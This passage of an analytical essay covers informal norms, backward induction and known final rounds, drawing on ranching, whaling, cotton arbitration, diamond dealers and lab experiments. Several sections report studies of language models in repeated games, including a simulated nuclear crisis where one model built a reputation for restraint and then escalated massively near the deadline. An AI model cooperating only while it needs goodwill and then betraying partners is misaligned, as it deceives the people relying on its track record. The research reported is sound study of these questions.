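Private reprisals are also easy to abuse. Because people punished in secret, neighbours could not reliably tell whether Heinz had shot Ellis's cows, as Ellis alleged, or Ellis had made up the charge to frighten him. One resident said that people in Oak Run had responded to Ellis's roaming herds by stealing his cattle, and joked that everyone there ate his beef. Anyone who stole cattle got free meat as well as revenge, and so had a reason to keep stealing after Ellis had been punished enough.

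Neither gossip nor theft made Ellis change his ways. Ranchette owners complained about him to the directors of the cattlemen's association, thinking that a big rancher would care about his reputation among other ranchers, but he did not seem to. He did respond when a county supervisor, John Caton, threatened to support closing the range unless Ellis fenced three miles of road where drivers kept meeting his cattle. The fence cost Ellis perhaps $10,000 and was the most expensive concession in the whole affair. Caton could get it because he had legal power. A few months later, under pressure from creditors, Ellis moved to another county and ordered his men to tear the fence down.

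### Closeness can also feed a conflict

In 1892 large cattle companies raised a private army and invaded Johnson County, Wyoming. Ellickson mentions the invasion in a footnote and says it was meant to stop small ranchers from using violence against the companies' cattle. The invaders killed two men before several hundred armed residents surrounded them, and federal cavalry ended the siege.

The risk of having a cow shot helped keep ranchers careful in Shasta County, but in Johnson County attacks on cattle gave one side a reason to go to war. The stakes there were far higher, since the companies feared for whole herds, and they could afford to hire gunmen. But the companies and the small ranchers were not close-knit to begin with, so this case has the same problem as the Shasta lawsuits. The invasion shows how far reprisals can escalate, but not whether a closer group would have stopped sooner.

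Lobster fishers in Maine treat the waters near their harbour as theirs, although the state does not recognise such claims, and they drive off intruders by cutting the intruders' trap lines. The conflict has occasionally become more violent. Fishers in one harbour may be on excellent terms with one another and use those ties to organise against the next harbour. In that case, anyone who looks only at relations within the group will overestimate how peaceful it is.

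Violence can also be worse inside a close community. The psychologist Dov Cohen found that tighter communities in the American South and West have more honour-related violence, such as fights over insults a man feels he must answer. Close ties help people enforce whatever norms they hold. Where neighbours despise a man who backs down, they gossip about him if he walks away from a fight, and the better they know one another, the harder it is for him to live it down. Cohen's finding is a correlation, so other differences between the communities might explain part of it. Still, it is a reason to find out whether members of a close-knit industry or profession respect people who compromise before assuming that they will handle a serious quarrel calmly.

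### Does costly conflict make people write better rules?

In *Conflict-Inhibiting Norms*, the economists Peter Leeson and Christopher Coyne argue that pessimism about large and violent disputes overlooks the fact that people gain more from having rules when fighting would do them more harm. They build on Harold Demsetz's theory that people establish property rights once a resource becomes valuable enough to justify the trouble. By the same reasoning, people who face ruinous conflict should be willing to put more effort into preventing it.

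The whaling captains' game shows how this could work. Two captains who steal from each other each get 1 a season, and with a working rule each would get 3. At d = 0.9, the improvement of 2 a season is worth 20 to each captain, counting the present season. If negotiating the rule and setting it up would cost each of them 30, they will not do it. If every whale becomes ten times as valuable, the improvement is worth 200 to each captain, and the rule is well worth setting up.

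Leeson and Coyne's most violent case is the border between England and Scotland from the thirteenth to the sixteenth century. The two kingdoms were often at war, neither kingdom's law covered cross-border crimes, and families on each side lived by raiding the other. The borderers developed shared customs, the *leges marchiarum* or laws of the marches, which banned murder and regulated the pursuit of thieves. A man whose goods had been stolen could chase the raiders across the border and kill them if he caught them in the act, but he had to tell the people he met there what he was doing. If he waited too long to set out, stricter rules applied.

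Once a month, the English and the Scots met for a "day of truce." The English picked six Scots as jurors and the Scots picked six Englishmen, and each jury heard the other side's complaints. No higher authority could enforce a verdict. If a guilty man would not comply, his side could hand over a relative or fellow clansman as a hostage until he did. The threat of a deadly feud backed this system. Anyone who murdered a man from another clan could expect that clan to come after the murderer's family, and the killing might go on for a long time.

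Leeson and Coyne say that the customs came nowhere near ending the violence and that feuds could be long and destructive. But they claim that the customs kept the borderers from wiping one another out. That is plausible, but we cannot observe the same border without the customs, and raiders who want something left to steal next year have reason not to destroy their victims even without the customs.

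An average pirate crew in the eighteenth-century Caribbean had about 80 armed men, and a brawl or a careless pipe near the gunpowder could kill them all. Crews agreed on written articles and elected a quartermaster to judge disputes and carry out punishments. On Bartholomew Roberts's ship, a man who cheated the company of even a dollar's worth of plunder could be marooned, and anyone with a quarrel had to settle it on shore with sword and pistol. These penalties could deter a man who did not care about his reputation. But a crew with an officer who can flog or maroon offenders is closer to a small government than to a group of neighbours who keep order through gossip.

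Somali clans spread large losses across many people. Members of a "diya-paying group", which can number from several hundred to several thousand people, agree to pay and receive compensation for bloodshed together. A payment that would ruin one family becomes a modest charge when a thousand members share it. Sharing the payment also gives every member a reason to restrain a relative who is looking for a fight. Ellis's insurer spread the cost of his settlement in much the same way, but its other customers had little ability to monitor his cattle.

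Leeson and Coyne argue convincingly that high stakes don't make informal rules impossible. People who expect repeated dangerous disputes have strong reasons to prepare for them, and some have done so ingeniously. But people may still break a rule they wanted. Two captains might sincerely agree beforehand to leave an extraordinarily valuable whale alone, yet whoever gets the chance to steal it may still gain more than his good standing is worth. The borderers and the pirates dealt with this by adding penalties harsher than exclusion, so their example gives no reason to expect informal rules to hold when a group raises the stakes without adding such penalties.

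The examples may also make success look more common than it was. Crews with workable articles stayed together long enough for someone to record the articles, but none survive from crews that fell out and destroyed their ships. To judge how often damaging conflict produces working rules, we would also need to count the failures.

Leeson and Coyne cite theoretical work by Stergios Skaperdas and others in which a longer future can make conflict more likely. This can happen if winning today makes the winner stronger in every later contest, because a victory now is worth more when the future matters more. In the captains' game, a thief gains once and then loses by it. But if a captain could use a stolen whale to buy a bigger ship, and then take whales from everyone else, a long future would give him more reason to steal.

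Leeson and Coyne also concede that boycotts do little to stop a physically stronger party from taking what it wants. The deadly feud was a deterrent only while a wronged clan could still strike back, so the border customs are little reason for reassurance about a race for a decisive AI advantage.

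## What a known last round does, in theory and in experiments

The border clans could threaten a feud because they expected to live near one another for generations. Suppose instead that two whaling captains know they will hunt in the same waters for three more seasons and then never meet or hear of each other again. With the usual payoffs, each captain gets 3 if neither steals, a lone thief gets 5 and his victim 0, and each gets 1 if both steal.

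In the third season, the victim of a theft will have no chance to retaliate, so the captains face a one-off prisoner's dilemma and both steal. Each captain can work this out in advance. He knows that staying honest in the second season won't keep the other honest in the third, so he steals in the second season too, and the same reasoning then applies to the first. Each captain ends up with 3 over the three seasons, when each could have had 9. Economists call this backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round to the first to find what self-interested players do in each. The same reasoning applies to a game of three hundred seasons.

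*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives the general proof for a game in which a donor can give up an amount c to help somebody else. In the last round, the donor loses c by helping and can't get anything in return, so a selfish donor refuses. In every earlier round, everyone will refuse later no matter what the donor does now, so a selfish donor refuses then too. Cooperation can survive a known end only if what people do now still affects how others will treat them later.

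Backward induction also requires a lot of confidence in other people's reasoning. In the third and last season, a captain needs to know only his own interests. To steal in the second, he must be sure that the other captain is selfish too. To steal in the first, he must be sure that the other captain is sure of his selfishness. With ten seasons, stealing in the first requires a chain of nine such beliefs.

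### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten published a puzzle about this reasoning in 1978. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town one local trader could open a rival shop. The traders decide one after another, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a trader stays out, he earns 1 and the chain earns 5 in that town. If he opens and the chain tolerates him, each earns 2. If he opens and the chain starts a price war, both earn nothing.

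In the twentieth and last town, the chain has nobody left to frighten off, so it does better to tolerate the newcomer and earn 2. The last trader can see this and opens his shop. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All twenty traders open, and the chain earns 40. Most people would instead expect the chain to fight the first few newcomers to frighten off the rest. If it fought the first three, scared off the next fourteen and tolerated the last three, it would earn 76. Selten accepted the proof but said he would fight if he ran the chain, and he had found that other mathematically trained people felt the same way.

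A known end gives people a reason to cheat in the captains' game and removes the reason to punish in Selten's. An enforcer who punishes only to keep the benefits of other people's cooperation will stop once those benefits are about to run out, so a group nearing its end may become lax about small offences before anybody commits a large one.

### Ways out of the argument

In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson changed one assumption by supposing that each captain thinks there is a small chance the other is a committed reciprocator, someone who stays honest as long as others are honest with him, even when he would gain by stealing. A selfish captain then has a reason not to steal early, because the theft would turn a reciprocator against him. He also has a reason to pass for a reciprocator, because the other captain will then keep trusting him. Both can therefore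 stay honest until near the end.

The chance can be small. Suppose a captain chooses between two plans for ten seasons, stealing every time or being honest until the other captain steals. Against someone who follows the honest plan, the honest plan earns 30 and constant theft earns 5 + 9 = 14. Against a constant thief, the honest plan earns 9 and constant theft earns 10. The honest plan is better if the chance that the other captain also follows it is above 1 in 17, or about 6%. With three seasons the chance must be above one third, and with two seasons the honest plan never does better.

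Stealing only in the last season works even better against an honest partner, bringing 32, so stealing doesn't disappear from the full model. But the number of seasons in which anyone steals stays below a limit that depends on how likely reciprocators are, not on how long the relationship lasts, so a longer relationship mostly adds honest seasons. Similarly, if the traders suspect that the chain store's owner might simply enjoy a fight, even a calculating owner gains by fighting early.

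The partner learns little from this kind of cooperation. A selfish captain who has been honest for eight seasons has the same record as a reciprocator, and the partner finds out which kind of captain he has only when it is too late to respond.

Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that cooperation can also survive among people who are all known to be selfish, provided that a single round has more than one stable outcome. Suppose the captains have a dangerous voyage home after their last hunt. If they sail together, each gains 3. If both go alone, neither gains anything, and a captain who waits for a partner who has already left loses 1. Sailing together and going alone are both stable, because a captain gains nothing by leaving a partner who is waiting or by waiting for one who has left. The captains can therefore agree to sail together if nobody steals during the hunt, and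 to go alone otherwise. Stealing would gain a captain 2 but lose him the 3 from sailing together, so both stay honest even though they know the voyage is their last dealing.

The threat's weakness is that both captains would still gain by sailing together after a theft. The thief can apologise and point this out, and if his victim is likely to give in, the threat deters nobody. A prisoner's dilemma played once has only one stable outcome, so it offers no such threat. In a real ending, it is worth checking whether the final dealing includes some benefit that people can withhold without losing anything themselves.

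Backward induction can also fail because the end is not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without limit. Suppose each captain has a private letter saying that the third season will be the last, and thinks the other expects many more. If he steals in the second season, he gets 5, and then 1 in the third, when neither trusts the other. If he waits until the third to steal, he gets 3 and then 5. Both captains therefore stay honest in the second season. Abraham Neyman proved in 1999 that very small gaps in common knowledge can make cooperation possible, even when both players almost certainly know the exact number of rounds. Publicly announcing the date a relationship will end may therefore do more damage than everyone privately guessing it.

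Roy Radner suggested a simpler explanation in 1986, that people may be content with a payoff close to the best one. A captain with an honest partner gets 32 over ten seasons if he steals at the end and 30 if he never steals. He might not think the extra 7% is worth the trouble.

### What people do when they know the last round

Selten and Rolf Stoecker ran an experiment in 1986 in which 35 people each played 25 matches of a prisoner's dilemma. Each match lasted ten rounds and was against a new anonymous partner. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected. As they gained more experience, they tended to defect earlier, as though they were learning backward induction one round at a time. In 1993, however, James Andreoni and John Miller reported that the first defection came later as players gained experience.

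Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reconciled these results in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). They re-analysed data from five earlier experiments with 340 people, then ran a new one with students at New York University, who played 20 or 30 matches each. Matches lasted either four or eight rounds, and the temptation to cheat was either mild or strong. When it was mild, the extra payoff from cheating a cooperative partner for one round equalled the difference between a round of mutual cooperation and a round of mutual defection. When it was strong, the extra payoff was two and a half times as large.

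The table shows how confident a player needed to be that the partner would cooperate until someone defected, calculated the same way as the captains' 1 in 17.

| Temptation | Rounds in a match | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation among practised players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 8 | 19% | close to 90% |
| Mild | 4 | 42% | mostly 40–60% |
| Strong | 8 | 39% | mostly 40–60% |
| Strong | 4 | 85% | about 20% |

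People seem to cooperate more in longer games mainly because they have more to gain from it. Many researchers had assumed the reason was that people find it hard to reason back through so many rounds, but the two middle rows are evidence against this. Although one game is twice as long as the other, both require about the same confidence in the partner, and players cooperated about equally often in the first round.

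Most players ended up using what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy. They cooperated as long as their partner did, until a round they had chosen in advance, and then defected for the rest of the match. If you expect your partner to start defecting in round five, your best reply is to start in round four. Your next partner may learn to expect that and start in round three.

Beginners were much more erratic and often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. In matches of eight rounds or more, less than half of the play in the first match fitted a threshold strategy, but by the last match more than 75% did in all but one of the versions Embrey and colleagues examined. As players became more consistent, they defected less often by accident in the early rounds, which made the average first defection later. But they also switched to defection deliberately in earlier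 rounds, which had the opposite effect. Depending on which change was faster, an experiment could seem to show people learning backward induction or unlearning it.

The deliberate switch to defection moved earlier only slowly. In the eight-round game with the mild temptation, excluding pairs in which someone defected in the first round, the most common round for a first defection moved about one round earlier every ten matches. By the thirtieth match, few people cooperated in the last round, but nearly everyone still cooperated in the first. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each person learned and used this to simulate many more matches. In this game, the simulated players were still cooperating in the early rounds after 1,000 matches, though less and less often. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. When the researchers simulated the people from the mild eight-round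 game with the strong temptation instead, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 matches. The payoffs therefore account for most of the difference in how fast cooperation declined.

Andrew Mao and colleagues reported in 2017 that the shift toward earlier defection can stop. In their experiment, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, and then its timing stabilized. About 40% of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, even though this cost them money. There were enough of these players to make it worthwhile for others to cooperate for most of a match. In simulations by Embrey and colleagues, the most cooperative players also slowed the decline in cooperation, but only a little.

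People could stop cooperating in the last round because they no longer need their partner's goodwill, or because they expect their partner to defect and don't want to be exploited. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens separated the two motives in 2012 by asking players what they would do if the current round was the last and if it was not. Someone who cooperates only if the game continues is cooperating for strategic reasons. Embrey and colleagues cite this study and another by Luís Cabral and co-authors as finding that most cooperation is strategic. A group with a long record of good behaviour may therefore contain far fewer sincerely cooperative people than it appears to.

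### Guessing when the end will come

Dal Bó also ran matches in which the players knew the number of rounds. Nearly half of the players cooperated in the first round of matches that ended at random after four rounds on average, compared with about a third in matches that always lasted four rounds. By the last round of the fixed matches, only about one in ten cooperated, roughly the same as among players who met just once.

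Making the end random does not fully solve the problem, because people may try to guess when it will come. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, John Duffy, Ed Hopkins and Tatiana Kornienko had people play against a robot and told them it would cooperate until they defected, then defect for the rest of the match. As in the captains' game, defecting was the better choice only if the chance of another round was below one half. That chance stayed the same throughout a match, so if cooperating was the better choice in the first round, it was the better choice in every round.

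Even so, a substantial minority cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently betting that the match was about to end. Duffy and co-authors call this end-timing. It became more common with practice, and there are signs that people who did better on a reasoning test were more inclined to do it, so it doesn't look like a beginner's mistake. Perhaps people think a match is more likely to end the longer it has lasted, as gamblers sometimes think a number is due. Members of an industry might make the same error about a technology that has been "nearly here" for years.

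The robot also shows how much the fear of being cheated first contributes to an early breakdown of cooperation. A player who knows the number of rounds, and knows that their partner will cooperate until the player defects, should cooperate until the last round and defect only then. Cooperation breaks down earlier because each player expects the other to defect in the last round and tries to defect first.

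### How much small stakes matter

Embrey and colleagues paid their students between $12.29 and $34.70 for about an hour and a half. In the game where cooperation lasted longest, several strategies earned almost the same amount, so a player who defected a round too late lost very little. Some of the cooperation near the end may have lasted simply because it cost players so little. People with a fortune at stake would presumably think harder about when to stop cooperating, and could pay advisers to help them decide.

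The slow pace is also hard to apply to a real relationship. The students had thirty chances to learn how matches end, and cooperation broke down earlier over time because they learned from each match. A company that faces a particular kind of ending only once gets no such practice. It may not see the end coming, or it may work out the whole chain of reasoning in one meeting and defect much sooner than any student did.

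Laboratory conditions can also make people less cooperative than they would be elsewhere. The players were anonymous, so what they did in the last round couldn't hurt their reputations outside the experiment, and they couldn't agree to extend the relationship.

In all of these experiments, the last round was worth the same as every other round, so a single defection at the end of a ten-round match affected only a small part of what the players could earn. People who worry about a decisive AI advantage have in mind a final round worth far more than all the earlier ones together. These experiments provide no direct evidence about a last round that is both known in advance and worth that much.

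### Language models in repeated games

Several research groups have had language models play similar games. Developers have since released more capable successors to the best-known of these models, so the results are evidence about the models tested and don't show how current ones behave.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with the same payoffs as the captains' game. The stronger models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, played each other and simple programmed strategies. The researchers told the models the chance that a match would end after each round, and varied that chance, so there was no known last round.

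| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

A selfish player with these payoffs has a reason to cooperate only if the chance of another round is at least 50%, so Gemini changed its behaviour in the direction theory predicts. GPT-4o-mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to. Successful strategies multiplied from one phase of the tournament to the next, and GPT-4o-mini soon died out in the version with a 75% chance of ending. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each version only once, but the difference at 75% is too large to put down to luck. Many other models also fail to respond as theory predicts. *CoopEval* (2026) found that the models it tested cooperated about equally often whatever the chance of another round.

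Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and told them how many rounds there would be, usually ten. The models differed most in the final round:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and about 57% of the time in the tenth.
- Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth and never cooperated in the tenth.
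- OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Affonso could not tell whether the large Claude models treated cooperation as worthwhile in itself or did not apply backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro behaved much as a selfish player should towards a partner known to reciprocate. The strongest models played each opponent only once in each game, and the opponents were programmed strategies. The results therefore can't show whether two such models would start defecting earlier and earlier against each other.

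Other studies found little sign of full backward induction. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters contributed more to a common pot when the number of rounds was open than when it was fixed. But in almost every setting with a fixed number of rounds, it still contributed its usual amount in the final round. It seems to have responded to the general description of the game without working out the implications of the last round. Smaller models did not distinguish between the two versions.

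Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, gave seven families of small open-weight models identical records of past play and asked for one decision. They told the models either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. In a game about a shared resource, the models held back 44% of the time in the final round and 59% of the time when more rounds were likely. This gap grew with further training, from 6 percentage points in the untuned models to 25 in the fully trained ones. In a game about paying into a common fund, the instruction made almost no difference on average. When the researchers said the game would probably continue, they also told the models that others would see their choice and told them to aim for long-run points, so the 15-point gap may not be due to the expected length alone.

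Some models failed to cooperate because they treated every round as if it were the last. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3-8B's written reasoning in the third round of a thirty-round match. The model calculated that if its opponent cooperated with probability p, cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1. Its calculation left out later rounds, and it defected. A one-sentence reminder that the best move now may not give the highest total made its cooperation with a generous partner much steadier. In groups playing ten-round matches, the study's small models also did not reliably follow the human pattern of cooperating first and defecting later. They often switched back and forth or defected early, apparently at random.

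Some high cooperation rates are not evidence about the effect of a known last round, because the players didn't know which round would be last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own first version for this reason. The models had cooperated in 89% to 95% of choices through all fifteen rounds, and the first version compared this with the constant defection that backward induction predicts, but nobody had told the models that there would be fifteen rounds. The same caution applies to *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which people played against GPT-5.2. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first, but the matches ended at random, so neither side knew which round would be last.

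### Deadlines in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, a model announced what it would do and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the 21 games had an explicit deadline.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 in the open-ended games to 900 in those with a deadline, on a scale where 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six games with a deadline. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, as losing models took risks they had avoided earlier.

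One game resembles the model of Kreps and his co-authors. Playing against Gemini, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, sometimes threatening more than it did. On turn 19, close to the deadline, it launched a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out war. Gemini had expected a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on its threats.

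Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, and acknowledges that their effect can't be separated from the rest of the story. Each pair of models also played only a few games. A deadline in a contest works differently from a last round between partners. The side that was behind faced certain defeat if it did nothing, so it had a reason to gamble even if it expected to meet its opponent again.

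### Signs that people expect an end

An outside observer usually can't ask a group's members how long they expect their dealings to last, and might not get an honest answer. The experiments suggest some patterns to look for, but these are inferences from small games, and nobody has tested them as a set of warning signs.

If people anticipate the end of their relationships, and those relationships end on different dates, the members of a group who are about to leave should break the rules first. Members with some time left should follow, because they expect their partners to defect soon. A general loss of trust, by contrast, would be more likely to affect old and new relationships alike.

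Once practised players reached the round in which they had planned to stop cooperating, they stopped and did not start again. People who defect by mistake or in anger have a reason to repair the relationship if they expect it to continue, so a member who defects and makes no effort to apologise or compensate may have decided that the relationship is nearly over. This sign is less useful with beginners, who switch between cooperating and defecting for no clear reason, and with some language models.

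Selten's chain store example is a reason to watch how the group deals with small offences. When members stop punishing someone they would once have shunned, they may have concluded that too little time is left for deterrence to benefit them. They may instead have become more tolerant or lost track of who did what, so it helps to know whether they still gossip about the offenders.

If behaviour worsens soon after people learn of a closing date, and the gains from cheating have not changed, the date is the most likely cause. A gradual decline is weaker evidence that the date is responsible. Defection alone does not show that an end is near, since Duffy's players defected because they expected the game to end, even though an end was no more likely than it had been in the first round.

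A record of cooperation is weak evidence of how a player will behave in the final round. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both often cooperated in earlier rounds but behaved differently in the tenth and last. How each model had ended matches against other players would have been a better guide. For a company or a government, the closest equivalent is how it treated partners in earlier agreements once it no longer needed them.

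## Trades near their end, and devices that kept merchants honest

Players in laboratory games usually stop cooperating shortly before a known end, but they are anonymous and play for small sums. A merchant leaving a trade may have a fortune to gain by cheating, but he also has relatives, neighbours and old partners who will remember what he did. The whaling, cotton and diamond trades offer some evidence of how merchants behave near the end, and diamond merchants in particular found ways to stay honest in what would otherwise have been their last deal.

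### Five lawsuits from the Sea of Okhotsk

Ellickson found only five reported American cases about who owned a whale taken at sea, and all came from the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan. Four concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862. The fifth was decided in 1872, but the report does not give the year of the catch. The American whaling fleet peaked at over 700 ships in about 1846 and began to decline in the 1850s. The Civil War then did it enormous damage.

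Ellickson suggests that some captains defected as the trade neared its end. In support, he points out that in two of the five cases both ships came from New Bedford, home to half the country's whaling ships in 1857. Captains from the same port had the most to fear from gossip at home, so informal order should have been strongest among them. If they were taking one another's whales and going to court over it, that order was failing.

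Alternatively, he suggests, the captains were confused about which rule applied. Most whales in the Sea of Okhotsk were bowheads, which are relatively passive, like the whales the British hunted off Greenland. The British rule, which required a line attached to the whale, may have suited these waters better than the American first-harpoon rule. Captains used to hunting sperm whales may have had trouble switching. If some switched and others did not, two honest captains could each believe that the same whale was theirs.

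In two of the cases, a crew anchored a dead whale, marked it with a flag on a pole and left it, and another crew cut it up the next day. American custom protected a flagged whale for a reasonable time, while the British rule let anyone take a whale once its crew had left it. The second crew may have been thieves, or they may have been following the British rule. The judge in one of these cases thought they should have known from the carcass that somebody had killed the whale within the past twelve hours, which makes theft more likely.

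A dispute that a Hawaiian court heard in 1863 looks more like an honest disagreement. The crew of the *Oregon* had badly wounded a whale and was about to lose it when the crew of the *Richmond* caught and killed it. A captain who no longer cared about his reputation would probably have kept the whale, but the *Richmond*'s captain handed it over and asked for half. The *Oregon*'s captain refused, and the court divided the whale equally.

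The dates also count a little against the idea that captains defected because they expected the trade to end. Someone who took another crew's whale in 1852 would have had to foresee the decline when it had barely begun. Decline may explain the lawsuits better than the thefts, because a victim who expects the trade to shrink has less reason to rely on gossip to punish the thief and may prefer to get what he can from a court.

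The historian Robert Deal, in *The Law of the Whale Hunt* (2016), argues that the norms were never as settled as Ellickson supposed. If he is right, whalers had no clear rule to begin with, so the lawsuits are not evidence that one broke down. Some of Ellickson's own evidence supports Deal's view. In the 1872 case, both sides agreed in writing that every whaler from Nantucket and New Bedford had followed the first-harpoon rule for as long as the oldest captains could remember. Ellickson thinks this claim is highly doubtful, since British cases and *Moby-Dick* describe other rules.

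But unsettled norms should also have caused trouble before the 1850s, and no American court reported such a case in the century before that. Perhaps captains used to negotiate when a whale's ownership was unclear, because they expected to meet again, and became less willing to compromise as the trade declined. Deal's account of the norms and Ellickson's account of the timing could then both be right.

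Some whaling customs survived the industry's decline. On Cape Cod, crews shot finback whales from a distance with explosive lances. The whales sank and washed ashore days later, and by custom whoever found one on the beach got a small reward from the crew that had killed it. In about 1880 a finder sold a whale to somebody else, and the judge in the resulting case found that the whole community generally accepted the custom. With so few cases on either side, whaling is only weak evidence that people defect when a trade nears its end.

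### Who goes to arbitration in the cotton trade

The cotton trade has a longer record. American cotton merchants and textile mills take disputes to private arbitration boards, which apply the trade's own rules. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein (2001), in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, classified the cases one board heard between 1975 and 1996.

| Type of dispute | Share of cases |
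|---|---|
| Clearly end-game: the two sides did not intend to deal with each other again | 54% |
| Arguably end-game: a subsidy made large sums depend on who had the cotton on one particular day | 18% |
| Mainly factual disputes about late payment or delivery | 27% |

Most of the clear end-game disputes began when a firm became insolvent or got into financial trouble, closed a cotton office or came under new control, or when somebody directly involved retired. A merchant who retires can usually still deliver what he promised, so if he doesn't, he has probably chosen not to. But the owners of an insolvent firm may want to keep their word and lack the money. The 54% includes both kinds of dispute, so it overstates how often people cheated because they had no future dealings to protect.

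The subsidy cases connect the two worries about informal order, high stakes and last rounds. Bernstein explains that the subsidy took these contracts out of the self-enforcing range and made it worthwhile for one side to end the relationship. The partners might otherwise have traded for years. An observer who noticed only that they never dealt again would conclude that the contract failed because it was their last, when it failed because the temptation was so large.

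Cotton traders are forgiving while they expect to keep dealing with each other. Weather, storage and transport can spoil a shipment, and a buyer often can't tell whether the seller cheated or was unlucky. If he punished every bad delivery, he would lose many honest suppliers. Traders therefore usually extend deadlines, accept substitute cotton or cancel deals several times before anybody asks for arbitration. They may also wait before gossiping, because listeners take a complaint more seriously when it describes a pattern.

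Even arbitration does not always end the relationship. Two mills told Bernstein that they would deal again with a merchant who complied with an award, probably after waiting a season or two. In 1976 a defendant wrote to an exchange official that he and the plaintiff had long been friends and expected to stay friends whatever the outcome.

The cotton trade's written contracts are stricter than its everyday habits. A buyer who has accepted late cotton for years can still insist on the written delivery date once he no longer trusts the seller, because the arbitrators refuse to treat his past patience as a change to the contract. An ordinary American court might decide that he had given up that right. As Bernstein argues, the arbitrators' strictness makes it safer for merchants to be lenient while they expect to keep trading, since they can still enforce the written contract when the relationship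 is ending.

### What arbitration records leave out

The 54% is a share of disputes, but someone deciding whether to trust a departing partner needs to know what share of endings go wrong. Suppose the board heard 100 cases, and 54 clearly arose from a relationship ending. If 540 relationships ended during those years, one in ten went to arbitration. If 5,400 ended, one in a hundred did. The board's records would be the same either way, because partners who part on good terms don't go to arbitration.

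Partners who expect to deal again also have more reason to settle privately. The invented figures below show how much this can distort the record.

| | Partners who expect to deal again | Partners whose dealings are ending |
|---|---|---|
| Broken contracts | 1,000 | 60 |
| Settled privately | 970 | 6 |
| Heard by the board | 30 | 54 |

In this example, almost all broken contracts occur between continuing partners, yet nearly two thirds of the board's cases come from partnerships that are ending. A high share of end-game disputes therefore shows that people near the end need arbitrators, but not how many of them cheat. To measure that, a researcher would need to take every merchant who retired or closed down in a given period and count how many left without paying or delivering.

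The records can miss how a bankruptcy affects creditors outside the trade. IDEX Online, a diamond trade publication, reports that the Israeli firm Zvi Gal Diamonds went bankrupt owing money to other dealers and to a bank. The dealers quickly worked out what they were owed. When the bank's receiver arrived, the goods were gone, and the bank complained in court that the firm had favoured some creditors over others. A study of disputes between dealers might not have included this case, because it ended smoothly within the trade, but the bank would have judged the trade's informal order differently.

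### How a diamond dealer passes on his reputation

Diamonds make it unusually tempting to cheat and disappear, because a thief can carry a fortune in a pocket, cross a border and sell stones that nobody can identify. Yet merchants routinely hand over diamonds before being paid. *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* (Richman, 2006) explains that they need credit because supply and demand are uneven over the year. De Beers, then the dominant supplier, held ten sales a year and required payment within seven days, while a manufacturer could take four months to sort, polish and sell the stones. American shops made 30% to 40% of their annual sales in November and December.

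The New York Diamond Dealers Club, which had about 1,800 members when Richman studied it, runs a trading hall and requires members to take their disputes to its arbitrators. It can fine or expel members. If someone doesn't pay a debt, the club posts their picture in its hall and shares it with other diamond exchanges around the world. These penalties deter dealers who want to keep trading diamonds, but someone who plans never to trade again has no reason to fear them.

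Family firms solve this problem for most dealers. When a young relative enters the trade, an older one sponsors him and promises to cover any losses he causes. The newcomer also inherits the family's reputation, good or bad. A dealer about to retire has a reason to pay his last debts, because his children will need other merchants to trust them. Richman argues that retirement may even make him more careful, since several relatives can rely on the same family reputation.

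The captains' game shows how large this effect could be. A good name that earns its owner an extra 2 a season is worth 18 at d = 0.9. If a retiring dealer leaves that name to two heirs, it is worth 36 to them together. If he values their money half as much as his own, he still has 18 to lose by cheating, the same as if he were going to trade for ever. With one heir, he has 9 to lose. If his only child takes up another profession, he has nothing to lose, unless other relatives are in the trade.

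The younger generation has its own reason to be honest. A junior employee who handles an uncle's diamonds can expect to share in the business one day, and would lose that share by stealing. An unrelated employee has no such expectation, which is one reason the trade distrusts outsiders. That distrust makes it hard for even an honest newcomer to get started.

### Brokers with no business to leave

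Many of the brokers and cutters in New York belonged to ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities. They did not own the stones they handled, and most had no firm to pass on. They hoped their sons would study religious texts, and many wanted to stop working to do the same. A broker might earn only 1% or 2% of a sale while carrying other people's diamonds without leaving a deposit.

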